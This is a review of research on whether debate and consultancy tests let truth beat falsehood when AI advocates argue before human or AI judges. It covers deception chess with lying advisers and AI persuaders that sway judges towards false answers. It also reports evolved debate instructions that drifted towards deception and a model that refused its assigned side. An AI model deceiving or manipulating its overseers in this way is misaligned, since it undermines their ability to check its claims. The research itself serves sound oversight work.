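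People can also accept a short proof without fully understanding it. Trouche and colleagues gave two new puzzles to each of 55 students in Neuchâtel whose groups had agreed on the right answer. One puzzle had the same structure as the original, and the other was altered so that the answer was impossible to tell. Only 31 of the 55 solved both.

The people arguing for the wrong answers were ordinary participants giving their honest reasons. On the puzzle about Linda, they usually said they hadn't been told whether she was married. Anyone who had solved the puzzle had already considered that, so the argument unsurprisingly persuaded nobody. An advocate who knew the proof and wanted to defeat it would look for a stronger argument.

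One student group in Neuchâtel understood the proof but rejected it because "married" and "not married" might not cover everyone, such as widowers or people in civil unions. Trouche and colleagues considered this objection defensible and left the group out of their results. Nobody has tested how many people who had solved the puzzle would change their minds after reading it.

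## Disagreements between experts and novices

People who heard the right answer to the puzzles could check it themselves, but a patient listening to two doctors who disagree usually can't check which one is right. In Plato's fourth-century BC dialogue *Gorgias*, the orator Gorgias boasts that if he and a doctor spoke before an assembly choosing a physician, the assembly would choose him. He also says he has often persuaded patients to accept medicine or surgery after their doctor had failed to.

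In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates gets Gorgias to admit that an orator is more convincing than a doctor about health only in front of a crowd, meaning people who know no medicine. The orator would be no more convincing than the doctor to people who do know medicine. Socrates concludes that when the orator wins, an ignorant person has persuaded other ignorant people better than someone who knows the subject.

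The example assumes that the listeners know no medicine, haven't seen either man treat anyone, and can judge only by the speeches. It also assumes that the orator speaks better than the doctor. A both-sides persuasion test would remove that difference by giving the doctor's case to an equally good orator, but the case still wouldn't gain any advantage from being true. If the listeners can't tell good medicine from bad, they may choose the treatment that sounds less painful.

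### Goldman's two experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked whether a novice who hears two supposed experts contradict each other can ever have good reason to believe one of them. The novice either has no opinions on the subject or doesn't trust the ones she has, and she can't become an expert before she has to decide.

Much of what the experts say is esoteric, meaning that the novice can't tell whether it is true. Goldman therefore distinguishes two ways she could learn from their arguments. In direct justification, she gains good grounds for believing the premises and for thinking they support the conclusion. In indirect justification, she judges how well each expert argues. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes, and the other can't do the same, the best explanation may be that the first knows more and is therefore more likely to be right.

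Goldman lists five sources of evidence that a novice might use:

1. The experts' arguments, including their replies to each other.
2. Agreement from other experts.
3. Assessments of the two by people qualified to judge their expertise, including academic degrees and other credentials.
4. Their interests and biases.
5. Their track records.

The philosopher Neil Levy criticises all five in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024). He argues that a novice needs expertise to apply them well, at least in the long-running disputes where she most needs help.

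### The five sources when the truth is unintuitive

Evolution is a useful test case because the false view is more intuitive. According to *Trust Me, I'm a Scientist* (2022), creationism appeals to people's intuitions about the essences of species. Suppose a novice watches a biologist debate a creationist. She can't assess the claims about fossils and genes, so she keeps track of whose points go unanswered. The creationist can use one sentence to raise a doubt that takes the biologist five minutes to answer, so the creationist may seem to know more by the end. Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too. Goldman saw part of this problem. He wrote that the sign of expertise he had in mind wasn't mere debating skill, and warned that coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. But he doesn't explain how a novice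 who sees only the performance could reliably tell knowledge from debating skill.

Counting the experts on each side looks easier. Goldman showed that it can mislead, using the same likelihood ratios that measure what persuasion is worth. Suppose expert X believes a claim, and expert Y agrees. Y's agreement adds evidence only if this ratio is above 1:

P(Y agrees | X believes it and it is true) / P(Y agrees | X believes it and it is false)

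If X would believe a claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, X's belief multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 4. An equally reliable Y who judges independently multiplies them by 4 again, for a total of 16. If Y instead believes whatever X believes, Y's belief leaves the odds unchanged, and so would the beliefs of a thousand more followers. Even someone who copies X only 40% of the time adds nothing if he is as likely to copy X when X is wrong as when X is right.

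Goldman wouldn't advise a novice to believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he thinks creationists rely more on their leaders' opinions than the scientists do. He assumes the novice knows about as much as most philosophers do about how each group forms its beliefs, which is a lot to expect.

Expert agreement may be stronger evidence when the answer is unintuitive. Experts who agree on an intuitive answer may only share the novice's intuition, but something else must have led them to an unintuitive one, even if it was only their teachers. Relying on expert agreement favors established truths such as evolution but works against a new discovery, which few experts accept at first.

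Another philosopher, John Pollock, suggested to Goldman that a novice with no evidence to the contrary may assume the experts are independent and count how many take each side. Goldman replied that people in the same field very often owe their views to a common third party, so independence is a poor default assumption. Levy objects that opponents of a consensus will call it groupthink, and the novice can't tell whether they are right. Scientists have to rely on one another, and only someone who knows the field can judge how much reliance is too much. A reviewer of Levy's paper suggested that novices could look for long traditions of training and citation, which real experts have and dissenters lack. Levy answered that this would expose cranks but not sophisticated imitators, who recruit people with good credentials and blame gatekeepers for their small numbers.

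Credentials have much the same strengths and weaknesses as agreement. Goldman treats a degree as a sign that established experts think its holder has mastered the field's methods and basic facts. That favours the biologist but would count against someone who had discovered that one of those basic facts was wrong. Levy adds that in lasting disputes both sides have excellent credentials. For example, Frederick Seitz, who helped promote doubt about climate change, had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences.

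Evidence about experts' interests doesn't depend on whether the truth is intuitive. Goldman cites a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The companies may also have chosen better drugs to study. Levy points out that climate sceptics accuse scientists of protecting their grants and reputations. The usual reply is that a scientist who overturned the consensus would become famous. Levy answers that overturning it would take years of work and the help of many other laboratories, which would be hard to get if the accusation were true.

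Track records are the most promising evidence for unintuitive truths, because a novice can check a result without finding the reasoning plausible. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will know. Goldman argues that a novice who sees someone repeatedly get such questions right can infer that the person has real expertise, especially when each question has too many possible answers for guessing to work. He concedes that jurors cannot look up the track records of the witnesses they hear.

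Levy objects that success is often harder to see than this. If new brake pads work, the driver knows that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not whether she needed them. Even experts disagree about how the 2008 recession affected deaths. One study attributed more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths to it, while other research finds that total mortality tends to fall in recessions.

Levy concludes that people use these criteria only to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the wrong institutions will respect the wrong credentials. That seems right about the disputes he discusses, such as those over climate change and lockdowns. But he also says that a dispute seldom lasts when the track record is easy to read. His examples are therefore disputes that track records have already failed to settle, so they make track records look less useful than they are.

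A both-sides persuasion test mainly gives the judge arguments, the first of the five sources and the least helpful one when the truth is unintuitive. Because the advocates argue for assigned answers, their own interests and credentials don't indicate which answer is right. They can still tell the judge about other experts, but she may not find this persuasive.

### Passing on an unintuitive belief

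Mercier and colleagues (2019), in *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs*, tested how well people pass on something they have accepted from an expert. Participants judged which line was longer in each of ten pairs of squiggly lines. Most people get the tenth pair wrong. After judging each pair, participants saw the answer of an "expert", supposedly one or more earlier participants, and could change their own. They then learned the correct answer.

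The researchers had invented the expert's answers to give participants good reason to defer by the tenth pair. Some participants had seen one person get all nine earlier questions right. Others had seen one person who was right whenever he was sure, or seven people whose majority was always right.

In a pilot study with 151 Americans, 71% got the tenth pair wrong at first, and about 74% of those then accepted the expert's answer. In the main experiment, 78% of the 299 participants in the United States and 87% of the 304 in Japan started with the wrong answer. Most of them deferred too, except for the Japanese participants who saw the confident person. That group had paid little attention to his confidence on any of the questions.

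Before learning whether the tenth answer was right, each participant wrote an argument to convince the next person and could earn a bonus if it was convincing. The expert's record had changed the minds of those who deferred, but a majority of them mentioned the expert in only one of the six groups, the Americans who had seen seven people's answers (57%). Some participants (24% in the United States and 11% in Japan) argued from how the lines looked, although they themselves had seen the opposite. Similarly, when Claidière and colleagues announced the answer to a reasoning problem in an earlier study, none of the people who accepted it on their authority mentioned the announcement when trying to convince someone else.

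A second experiment, with 306 Americans and 304 Japanese, tested whether the expert's record would have worked as an argument. These participants did the first nine pairs without help. On the tenth, they read a message that gave the right answer and an explanation, such as that the person who chose it had been right on all nine earlier questions. With the confident-person groups excluded, their odds of switching were 65% lower in the United States and 92% lower in Japan than those of people who had watched the expert's record build up. For example, if 75% of people in each country switched after watching the record build up, about 51% in the United States and 19% in Japan would switch after reading the message.

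Readers had to take the message on trust. Mercier and colleagues acknowledge that some may have doubted it, even though readers knew the writer would earn a bonus if they answered correctly. Doubt would be sensible in a both-sides test, because the advocate for the wrong line could claim an equally good record. *Counterintuitive Pseudoscience Propagates by Exploiting the Mind's Communication Evaluation Mechanisms* (2021) argues that people may also accept counterintuitive falsehoods by deferring to a source that only seems authoritative. A tester who wants track records to count should therefore let the judge watch the predictions succeed or fail.

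### Deception chess

In deception chess, a weak player faces a stronger opponent with the help of three advisers who are stronger still. One adviser wants the player to win, and the other two secretly try to make the player lose. The organiser, who writes under the name Zane, meant the setup as a small model of people taking advice from AI systems that might be lying. Zane described the first game in *Deception Chess* (2023).

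Alex, a chess player rated roughly 800 to 900, played against a computer program with help from advisers rated about 1,500 to 1,600. Zane, the honest adviser, estimated the program's rating at 1,200 to 1,300. Alex won but ended up 70% confident that one of the liars was the honest adviser. That liar had given mostly good advice, planning to betray Alex later, but the program's position collapsed before he could. When Zane recommended a queen move, the same liar talked Alex out of it by claiming that the queen would get trapped. He had made this up, but computer analysis later showed that the danger was real. Near the end, Zane suggested a sacrifice that would have led to a simple win, but everyone was suspicious of it and Alex played something else.

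Alex did well by judging the moves instead of the advisers, and found it much easier to compare suggested moves than to think of good ones. The result is some evidence that the advice helped, since a player rated 400 points below an opponent should score only about 9%. But the ratings were rough guesses, and the computer made several simple mistakes.

In the second game, the player was new to chess and the advisers were rated about 1,900. The gap in skill was so large that they could discuss only a move or two ahead with him and otherwise had to appeal to general principles, which made it harder for the honest adviser to justify his suggestions. Late in the game, one of the liars recommended capturing a rook. The honest adviser insisted this was a terrible blunder, but time was short and the player took the rook. The opponent then took the player's queen and won. Afterwards the player said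 he had been sure the adviser who recommended the capture was lying.

Zane organised only two games, and one win in two would be compatible with almost any true success rate, from about 1% to 99%, even if the games had been alike. The games also differed in the size of the skill gap, and the second player was confused about chess notation and didn't know that there were two liars. Nobody played the same opponents without advice, or with three honest advisers, so we can't tell from these games how much harm the lying did.

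### When the judge can't check the decisive step

Chess players can find out who is right by playing the suggested moves and seeing who wins. Zane forbade the advisers from playing test games, because people can't rehearse the decisions the game was meant to represent. Without such a check, a beginner who hears that a move is good "because it controls the centre" and bad "because it weakens the king" may understand both reasons and still not know which matters more.

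When an answer can be demonstrated, as in the Linda puzzle, the judge can check the decisive step herself. But a patient who hears that a drug works only in people with a certain gene may be unable to tell whether the supporting studies were sound. If the opposing advocate says they were badly designed, the patient may find both advocates equally persuasive, though an expert who read the studies might find the question easy.

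Suppose a tenth of judges can check the decisive step and choose the true answer, and the rest can't check it. If the rest split evenly, the true answer gets 55% of the judges. A tester would need about 800 judges to be reasonably sure of telling that apart from a tie. But when the truth is unintuitive, the judges who can't check the step probably won't split evenly. If 70% of them follow their intuition, the true answer gets only 10% + 0.3 × 90% = 37%, and recruiting more judges makes the tester more confident of the wrong answer. For the true answer to win a majority, about 29% of judges would have to be able to check the step.

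A tie can therefore mean that the evidence is balanced or that the judges can't tell which case is stronger. Socrates' distinction between the crowd and those who know suggests testing this by repeating the debate before experts. If doctors clearly side with one advocate where patients were divided, the tie probably came from the patients' lack of knowledge. If no expert audience exists, the tester may be able to train one. Chess grandmasters, for example, learned new concepts from the AI program AlphaZero.

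If both arguments persuade the patient equally, she can discard them, but she shouldn't conclude that the two answers are equally likely. Her own intuition may also be unreliable. Scott Alexander deferred to the professors instead, which meant relying on credentials and agreement among experts.

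## What tests with AI advocates have found

An AI system can argue for either answer as often as an experimenter likes, so researchers can run hundreds of sessions, whereas Zane ran two games of chess. Most of these researchers wanted to know whether debate or consultancy makes judges more accurate. Their data can also serve as both-sides persuasion tests, because they know the right answers and assign advocates to true and false answers alike. In a debate, one judge hears both cases, while in consultancy the tester compares sessions in which the consultant argued for the truth with sessions in which it argued for a falsehood.

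### Agent score difference

Judge accuracy is a poor measure of whether truth has an advantage. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with a judge who believes whatever an AI system tells her. When the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to defend on a sample of school maths problems, it chose the right one more than 90% of the time. The judge would therefore be right equally often, although she would have believed a wrong answer just as readily.

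They propose measuring the agent score difference (ASD) instead:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer after an advocate has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability she gives the false answer after an advocate has argued for that. In consultancy the two numbers come from separate sessions, so they needn't add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. This is the logarithm of 0.8/0.6 ≈ 1.33, a ratio that closely resembles the likelihood ratio for persuasion but uses the judge's degree of belief instead of the share of judges persuaded. An ASD of zero, the credulous judge's score, means the truth has no advantage. A negative ASD means the false answer is easier to argue for.

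Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school maths problems, each with a plausible wrong answer. Three stronger models argued and a small one, GPT-4o mini, judged. Logarithms become infinite if a judge gives an answer zero probability, so they reported their results on a scale from −2 to 2 based on squared errors.

| What the judge received | Average ASD |
|---|---|
| No argument | 1.24 |
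| One argument | 1.23 |
| A conversation with a consultant | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| A debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate scored highest, but most of its score reflects what the judge already believed. Before anyone argued, the judge gave the right answer an average probability of about 81% (a score of 1.24 on this scale), and debate raised that to between 84% and 86%. The judge did much worse after questioning a consultant than after reading a single argument. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that the questioning made this weak judge easier to manipulate.

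These are averages, and an average of 1.4 can include strongly negative scores on a few problems. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work look at the worst scores, because a rare failure could be catastrophic. Those scores would also be useful to a tester worried about counterintuitive truths.

### Debates about a hidden text

Many later experiments build on *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024). The judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that only the AI advocates could read. The advocates could quote from the story, and software showed the judge which quotations were genuine. People answered 60% of questions correctly without help, 78% after a consultancy and 88% after a debate.

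The judges therefore erred in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all 161 errors and recorded the causes, often more than one for each. In the debates, the main ones were:

- The correct debater chose poor quotations (67% of errors).
- The correct debater didn't respond adequately to the opponent (26%).
- The correct answer was hard to show by quotation (26%).
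- The judge misread something or missed key evidence (25%).
- The correct answer was only implicit in the story (14%).
- A wrong intuition misled the judge (5%).

True answers that were hard to show by quotation therefore lost in about 3% of all debates (26% of 12%), and implicit ones lost in a little under 2%. These figures don't show how often such answers lose when they come up, because Khan and colleagues looked for these features only in the errors. Answers that were hard to show by quotation lost nearly every time if they came up in 3% of all debates, but only about one time in ten if they came up in 30%.

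Wrong intuitions caused few errors partly because the judges had few intuitions about stories they hadn't read. Khan and colleagues also used only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and called unambiguous. This excluded questions whose true answer a careful reader might reject.

Between four and eight judges answered each question in each type of session. When Khan and colleagues pooled the judges' verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy after debate rose from 88% to 95–98%, which means the pooled verdict was wrong on only one or two of the 47 questions. Pooling can't correct a mistake that most judges share, so the large improvement suggests that the set contained hardly any counterintuitive questions.

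In these experiments, more persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less so. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, found a similar pattern when they evolved debating instructions over 20 generations, keeping those that won most often. In one run, the instructions with the highest win ratings also led to the most accurate verdicts (r = 0.89, on only 10 questions). But in another run, instructions to deceive overtook instructions to argue rationally in the last two generations.

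### Judges with opposed beliefs about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested AI advocates with claims about COVID-19, a subject people have stronger opinions about than stories they have never read. Its judges were 34 people who accepted mainstream science about the disease and 34 who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. They assessed specific claims, such as that men often have more antibodies than women after exposure. They gave an answer and a confidence rating, went through three rounds with one or two advocates, and answered again. The advocates were copies of GPT-4o and could cite both reliable sources and misinformation.

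Judges' accuracy rose from 63% to 70% across 448 debates but fell from 61% to 60% across 448 consultancies. Mainstream judges' accuracy rose from 64% to 71% in debates and fell from 63% to 56% in consultancies. Sceptical judges improved in both, from 62% to 69% in debates and from 59% to 64% in consultancies.

Debate helped mainstream judges mainly by keeping them from abandoning correct answers. These judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Among sessions they began with the right answer, the figures are about 13% and 36%. Sceptical judges showed no clear difference between the two methods. Some of debate's advantage may come from how judges were selected, because the researchers picked 51 of the 68 for the debates after seeing how thoughtfully they had handled the consultancies.

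The consultancies in which the consultant argued against the judge's first answer are a simple both-sides test. Consultants arguing for the truth converted 62 of 83 judges (75%), and those arguing for a falsehood converted 71 of 140 (51%), which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 in favor of the truth. But consultants arguing for a falsehood converted more judges in total, because more judges had started with the right answer, and the share of judges who were right fell from 63% to 59%.

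The researchers also divided the results by how confident judges were at the start. This breakdown is more relevant to counterintuitive truths, because a judge who confidently rejects a true claim is in the same position as most readers of the Monty Hall problem.

| Confidence at the start | Wrong to right, debate | Right to wrong, debate | Wrong to right, consultancy | Right to wrong, consultancy |
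|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 62% | 12% | 54% | 41% |
| 40% to 70% | 50% | 20% | 47% | 36% |
| Above 70% | 33% | 13% | 42% | 27% |

Among confident judges, debate converted a third of those who were wrong and 13% of those who were right. Truth therefore had the better conversion rate, but two-thirds of the confidently wrong judges stayed wrong. Suppose every judge of some claim is this confident and changes her mind at these rates. If a share s starts with the right answer, the share who end with it is

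0.87 × s + 0.33 × (1 − s)

This exceeds one half only if s is above about 31%. A true answer that began with 20% of the judges would end with about 44%, so a test decided by the final share would reject it. The real threshold may be higher, because these rates come from all the claims together, and the truth may be harder to argue for on a claim that most people get wrong.

The claims don't seem to have been counterintuitive for either group as a whole. Mainstream and sceptical judges began with nearly the same accuracy, so their general beliefs about the pandemic had little effect on how they judged these details.

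Only AI judges assessed the climate claims in this study. A truthful consultant made them more accurate and a deceptive one made them much less accurate, while debate gave steadier results. One of the two judges, GPT-4o, was affected by whether the correct debater spoke first. The researchers also had AI judges assess the COVID-19 claims after giving them the backgrounds and beliefs of the human judges. These AI judges were right after 78.5% of debates, compared with 70.1% for people. But they gave the same verdict as the person they imitated only 66% of the time, so testers can't rely on them to show what people would find persuasive.

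### Advocates who argue against their own view

Jones and colleagues' human advisors were more persuasive when they believed the false answer they defended, and the same may be true of AI models. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, four AI models debated 145 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas. The researchers had asked each model the questions repeatedly and in different words, and kept only those on which every model's view stayed the same. All four models were more persuasive when defending their own view.

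However, when GPT-5 compared two arguments by the same model, with no indication of which one matched the model's own view, it usually preferred the one against that view. It rated these arguments as clearer, more relevant and better supported. The models also often chose to argue against their own view when the judge was known to disagree with it. In debates where the advocates took turns, the second speaker usually had a large advantage.

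The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, may have been following its own opinions. For a given question, it picked the same answer about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating. AI models trained on similar text may share many moral opinions, so a debater's own view could win often because the judge already held it. That would also explain why the models could win more often with arguments that GPT-5 rated worse. The study can't distinguish this effect from an advantage of arguing sincerely. It also can't show whether truth has an advantage, because its questions have no agreed answers.

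### Confident falsehoods and common misconceptions

TruthfulQA is a set of questions built around common misconceptions, such as the belief that sharks can't get cancer, so it is a promising source of counterintuitive truths. Agarwal and Khanna (2025) used it in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* to test five small AI models, with the same model arguing both sides and judging. The contest was deliberately uneven, since the advocate for the true answer had to explain it neutrally, while the advocate for the false one had to defend it forcefully and admit no doubt. Neither advocate could reply to the other.

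Agarwal and Khanna measured how often the judge chose the false answer, giving more weight to confident verdicts:

Confidence-weighted override rate = total confidence in wrong verdicts / total confidence in all verdicts

If a judge is wrong about two questions with confidence 0.9 and right about eight with confidence 0.6, the rate is 1.8/6.6, or 27%, although only 20% of the verdicts are wrong. All five models sometimes chose the false answer with high confidence. Only one side was told to be forceful, so the results show that a confident style can beat a neutral one, but not that a false answer would beat a true one if both advocates argued equally hard.

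Agarwal and Khanna found that some categories of misconception misled the AI judges less than science questions did, although many categories were small. Most of the models also did worse on ordinary questions than on those that TruthfulQA labels adversarial. These results count against the idea that misconceptions are especially persuasive to these judges. One possible reason is that AI models were trained on many articles correcting famous myths. If so, a truth that is counterintuitive to people may be familiar to an AI judge. Testers therefore have to measure which answers seem obvious to the judges they use, and not assume that all judges share the same intuitions.

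### Persuading people of true and false claims

In other experiments, the same AI model tried to persuade people of both true and false answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. A persuader, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random. Human persuaders earned a bonus if they succeeded.

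People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. Claude raised accuracy by 12 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15 points when it argued for wrong ones. Human persuaders raised accuracy by 8 points and lowered it by 8. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 raised accuracy by 8 points and lowered it by 18.

These figures seem to favour falsehood because arguments for wrong answers had more people to convert. If nobody moved away from the answer they heard a case for, Claude converted 12 of every 30 people who would have been wrong (about 41%) to the right answer, and 15 of every 70 who would have been right (about 22%) to the wrong one. For human persuaders, the rates are 26% and 11%. As in the COVID-19 consultancies, arguments for the right answer had a higher conversion rate, but arguments for the wrong answer converted at least as many people.

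Practice made people warier of the AI. The success rate of Claude's false arguments fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each further question, while the rate for its true arguments showed no clear decline. But people could also come to distrust honest advice. After they had stayed at least 80% sure of a right answer that Claude argued against, they followed Claude 60% of the time, down from 73%. When a test uses the same judges for many questions, the early questions are therefore likely to affect answers to the later ones.

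Costello and colleagues tested newer models in their experiments on conspiracy theories. The table gives the average change in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, after a model argued against or for a theory. Most of the theories were false, so the column for arguments against them mostly shows persuasion towards the truth.

| Model | Fall in belief after arguing against | Rise in belief after arguing for |
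|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 12.1 | 13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 12.9 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4o with orders to use only accurate claims | 11.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 16.1 |
| Grok 4 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

Truth had a consistent advantage only when GPT-4o was told to be accurate. Even then, much of the advantage came from conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory and often argued against it. In conversations where it followed its instructions, the effects of arguing for and against a theory differed by only about three points. Only 6% of its claims for the theories were clearly false, so it persuaded people mainly by selecting true facts and leaving out context, which fact-checking each sentence wouldn't have prevented.

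When Costello and colleagues asked a fourth recent model, GPT-5.2, to argue for a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations, and average belief fell by 14 points. This is good behaviour in a public chatbot, but it spoils a both-sides persuasion test, which needs both cases argued in earnest.

The participants began undecided, so the experiments show little about how well an AI system could argue for a truth that people firmly reject.

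### Why average accuracy can't answer the question

None of the studies covered here reports separate results for true answers that most judges rejected at first. Agarwal and Khanna divided their questions by topic and by TruthfulQA's adversarial label. Liu and colleagues divided theirs by kind, including one they called "illusion" questions, but a category's name doesn't show how many people would get each question wrong. The COVID-19 study divided judges by their first answer and their confidence, but a judge can be wrong about a claim that most people get right, and she may be easy to persuade of the truth.

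Judges can have high average accuracy even if they get most questions with counterintuitive answers wrong. Suppose that 90 of 100 questions have true answers that seem plausible, and judges get 95% of these right after a debate. The other ten have counterintuitive answers, and judges get only 20% of them right. Overall accuracy is 87.5%, almost the same as the 88% that Khan and colleagues found. Judges who got 87.5% of each kind right would have the same average.

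An analysis that separated the two would have four steps:

1. Ask one group of judges every question without any arguments, and record how many choose each answer.
2. Call the less popular answer to each question the surprising one. It will be true for some questions and false for others.
3. Have advocates argue the questions before a second group, and record the share who end up choosing the surprising answer.
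4. Compare true and false surprising answers that started with the same support.

Without the last step, a test that always favoured surprising answers would look perfect. A researcher could make the comparison with a regression, using logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x)):

logit(final share) = a + b × logit(starting share) + T × (c + d × logit(starting share))

T is 1 if the surprising answer is true and 0 if it is false, so the part in brackets is truth's advantage. Suppose c is 1 and d is 0.4. On an evenly balanced question, where half of the judges favor the answer at the start, being true multiplies its final odds by about 2.7. On a counterintuitive question, where only a tenth of them do, the multiplier is about 1.1, which is almost no advantage.

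Liu and colleagues' first experiment produced data that could be used this way. The quiz drew on 54 questions, and 180 people took it alone. They gave about 33 answers to each question, enough for a rough measure of how popular each answer was. Another 354 people took the quiz with Claude and gave about 33 answers per question for each side that Claude argued. Each of them heard only one side's case, so the data would test persuasion without rebuttals.

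The main limit would be the number of counterintuitive truths. People working alone were right 70% of the time, so there may have been few questions that most of them got wrong, and recruiting more judges wouldn't add more. Even if the test supported all ten counterintuitive truths in a set, it could still reject about a quarter of such truths in general.

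## Would the test reject true superhuman insights?

Suppose an AI system knows far more than the people judging it, and some of what it knows sounds wrong to them. A short argument concludes that a both-sides persuasion test would throw those truths away:

1. The test supports an answer only if its advocate beats an equally able opponent before the judge.
2. A system that knows more than its judges will hold some truths that are counterintuitive and that nobody can demonstrate to them in the time available.
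3. On these questions, the advocate of the intuitive but wrong answer wins or ties.
4. So the test rejects these truths.

### Learning from a defeat

The test as described requires an answer to win, but a tester could also learn from a loss. Suppose false surprising answers usually persuade about 10% of the judges, and one surprising answer persuades 35%. It lost, but it did much better than false answers usually do, which is evidence that it is true. A tester who knew how true and false surprising answers usually score could interpret every result this way, without needing a winner.

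To learn the usual scores, though, she would need many surprising answers that people already know to be true or false, which by definition excludes superhuman insights. Scores on trick puzzles may be a poor guide to scores on questions that no human can answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gives a similar warning about experiments in which a weak AI model judges a stronger one. The two models have similar designs and training data, and the gap between people and a superhuman system may lead to different failures.

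### Truths that nobody can demonstrate

Recent mathematics is the best evidence that superhuman insights can be demonstrable. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place n points on a flat surface. He conjectured that the number grows only barely faster than n. In 2026 an internal model at OpenAI proved him wrong by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs, for a fixed ε above zero. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that perhaps most experts had believed the conjecture.

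The experts had a reason to believe Erdős's conjecture. Timothy Gowers, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the remarks, explained that it implies a related conjecture, which other mathematicians had since proved, so it seemed likely that someone would eventually prove Erdős's too. Gowers had thought about the problem a little and never considered looking for a counterexample. An advocate for the conjecture might well have won a debate before mathematicians in April 2026, but the argument carried no weight once the disproof existed. Daniel Litt, whom researchers at OpenAI asked to check the disproof, soon convinced himself that it was correct.

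Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* describes a case that was even easier to check. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which says that a certain class of functions built from polynomials can always be reversed. Several mathematicians, some of them famous, had offered proofs that turned out to contain subtle errors. Alpöge's counterexample is a function that sends several points to the same place, so it can't be reversed, and it fits in a single social media post.

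These cases don't refute the argument, which requires only that some truths can't be demonstrated. They are also the cases people would hear about, because nobody announces a theorem that an AI system believes but can't prove. A proof that convinces one judge may not help another. Gowers wrote that he didn't know enough algebraic number theory to assess the unit distance disproof in detail, so a layperson couldn't either. She could trust Litt, but then she would be relying on an expert's verdict, not on how persuasive she found the argument. Outside mathematics there is often no proof to check, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* warns that AI judges may find it much harder there to tell plausible arguments from sound ones.

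Perhaps the AI system could teach its judges what they need to know. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched the chess program AlphaZero for ideas missing from human games and showed examples to four of the world's best players. In one position, most players would capture with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. All four players became better at finding AlphaZero's moves. But the researchers had kept only ideas that another AI program could learn, and nobody argued for the rook capture, as someone would in a both-sides test. The study is good evidence that experts can learn some superhuman knowledge, but it doesn't show how much they can't learn.

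Longer debates may not help much. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, AI judges did about as well after reading a single critique of an answer as after also reading rebuttals.

A judge can sometimes accept a claim without following the argument for it. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person accepts an AI system's claim only if it passes a series of checks, each with a known limit on how often it lets a false claim through. If the limit is one half and the checks are independent, a false claim will pass ten checks less than once in 1,000 attempts. But someone has to supply these checks and estimate how often people make mistakes carrying them out. If the system's knowledge comes from faint patterns in data, there may be no suitable check.

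### Whether the intuitive error wins

The argument is ambiguous because "demonstrate" could mean two things. If it means "persuade the judge", undemonstrable truths fail to win by definition, but there may be few of them. If it means "prove from premises the judge accepts", there are probably a great many undemonstrable truths, but some could still win, because people accept most of what they believe without proof.

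Debate can help people judge more accurately without proving anything to them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people read short debates about unfamiliar science and technology, with at most 300 words from each side, and their accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. That still left 42% of their answers wrong. When copies of one AI model discussed the debates afterwards, copies in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

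The safer claim is therefore that the intuitive but wrong answer usually wins when nobody can prove the truth. How much this matters depends on how often it wins, and on how often the test wrongly supports a surprising answer when the intuitive one is true.

### An invented test on 1,000 questions

Suppose an overseer asks an AI system 1,000 questions, each with one intuitive answer and one surprising answer. The intuitive answer is true for 900 of them, and the surprising answer is true for the other 100. The test finds the truth on 95% of the 900 but on only 30% of the 100. These figures are invented.

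| | Test supports the intuitive answer | Test supports the surprising answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitive answer is true | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Surprising answer is true | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The test is right 885 times. An overseer who ignored the AI system and always chose the intuitive answer would be right 900 times, so she would do worse by adopting the test's verdicts. The test finds a few surprising truths, but it gets a larger number of ordinary truths wrong.

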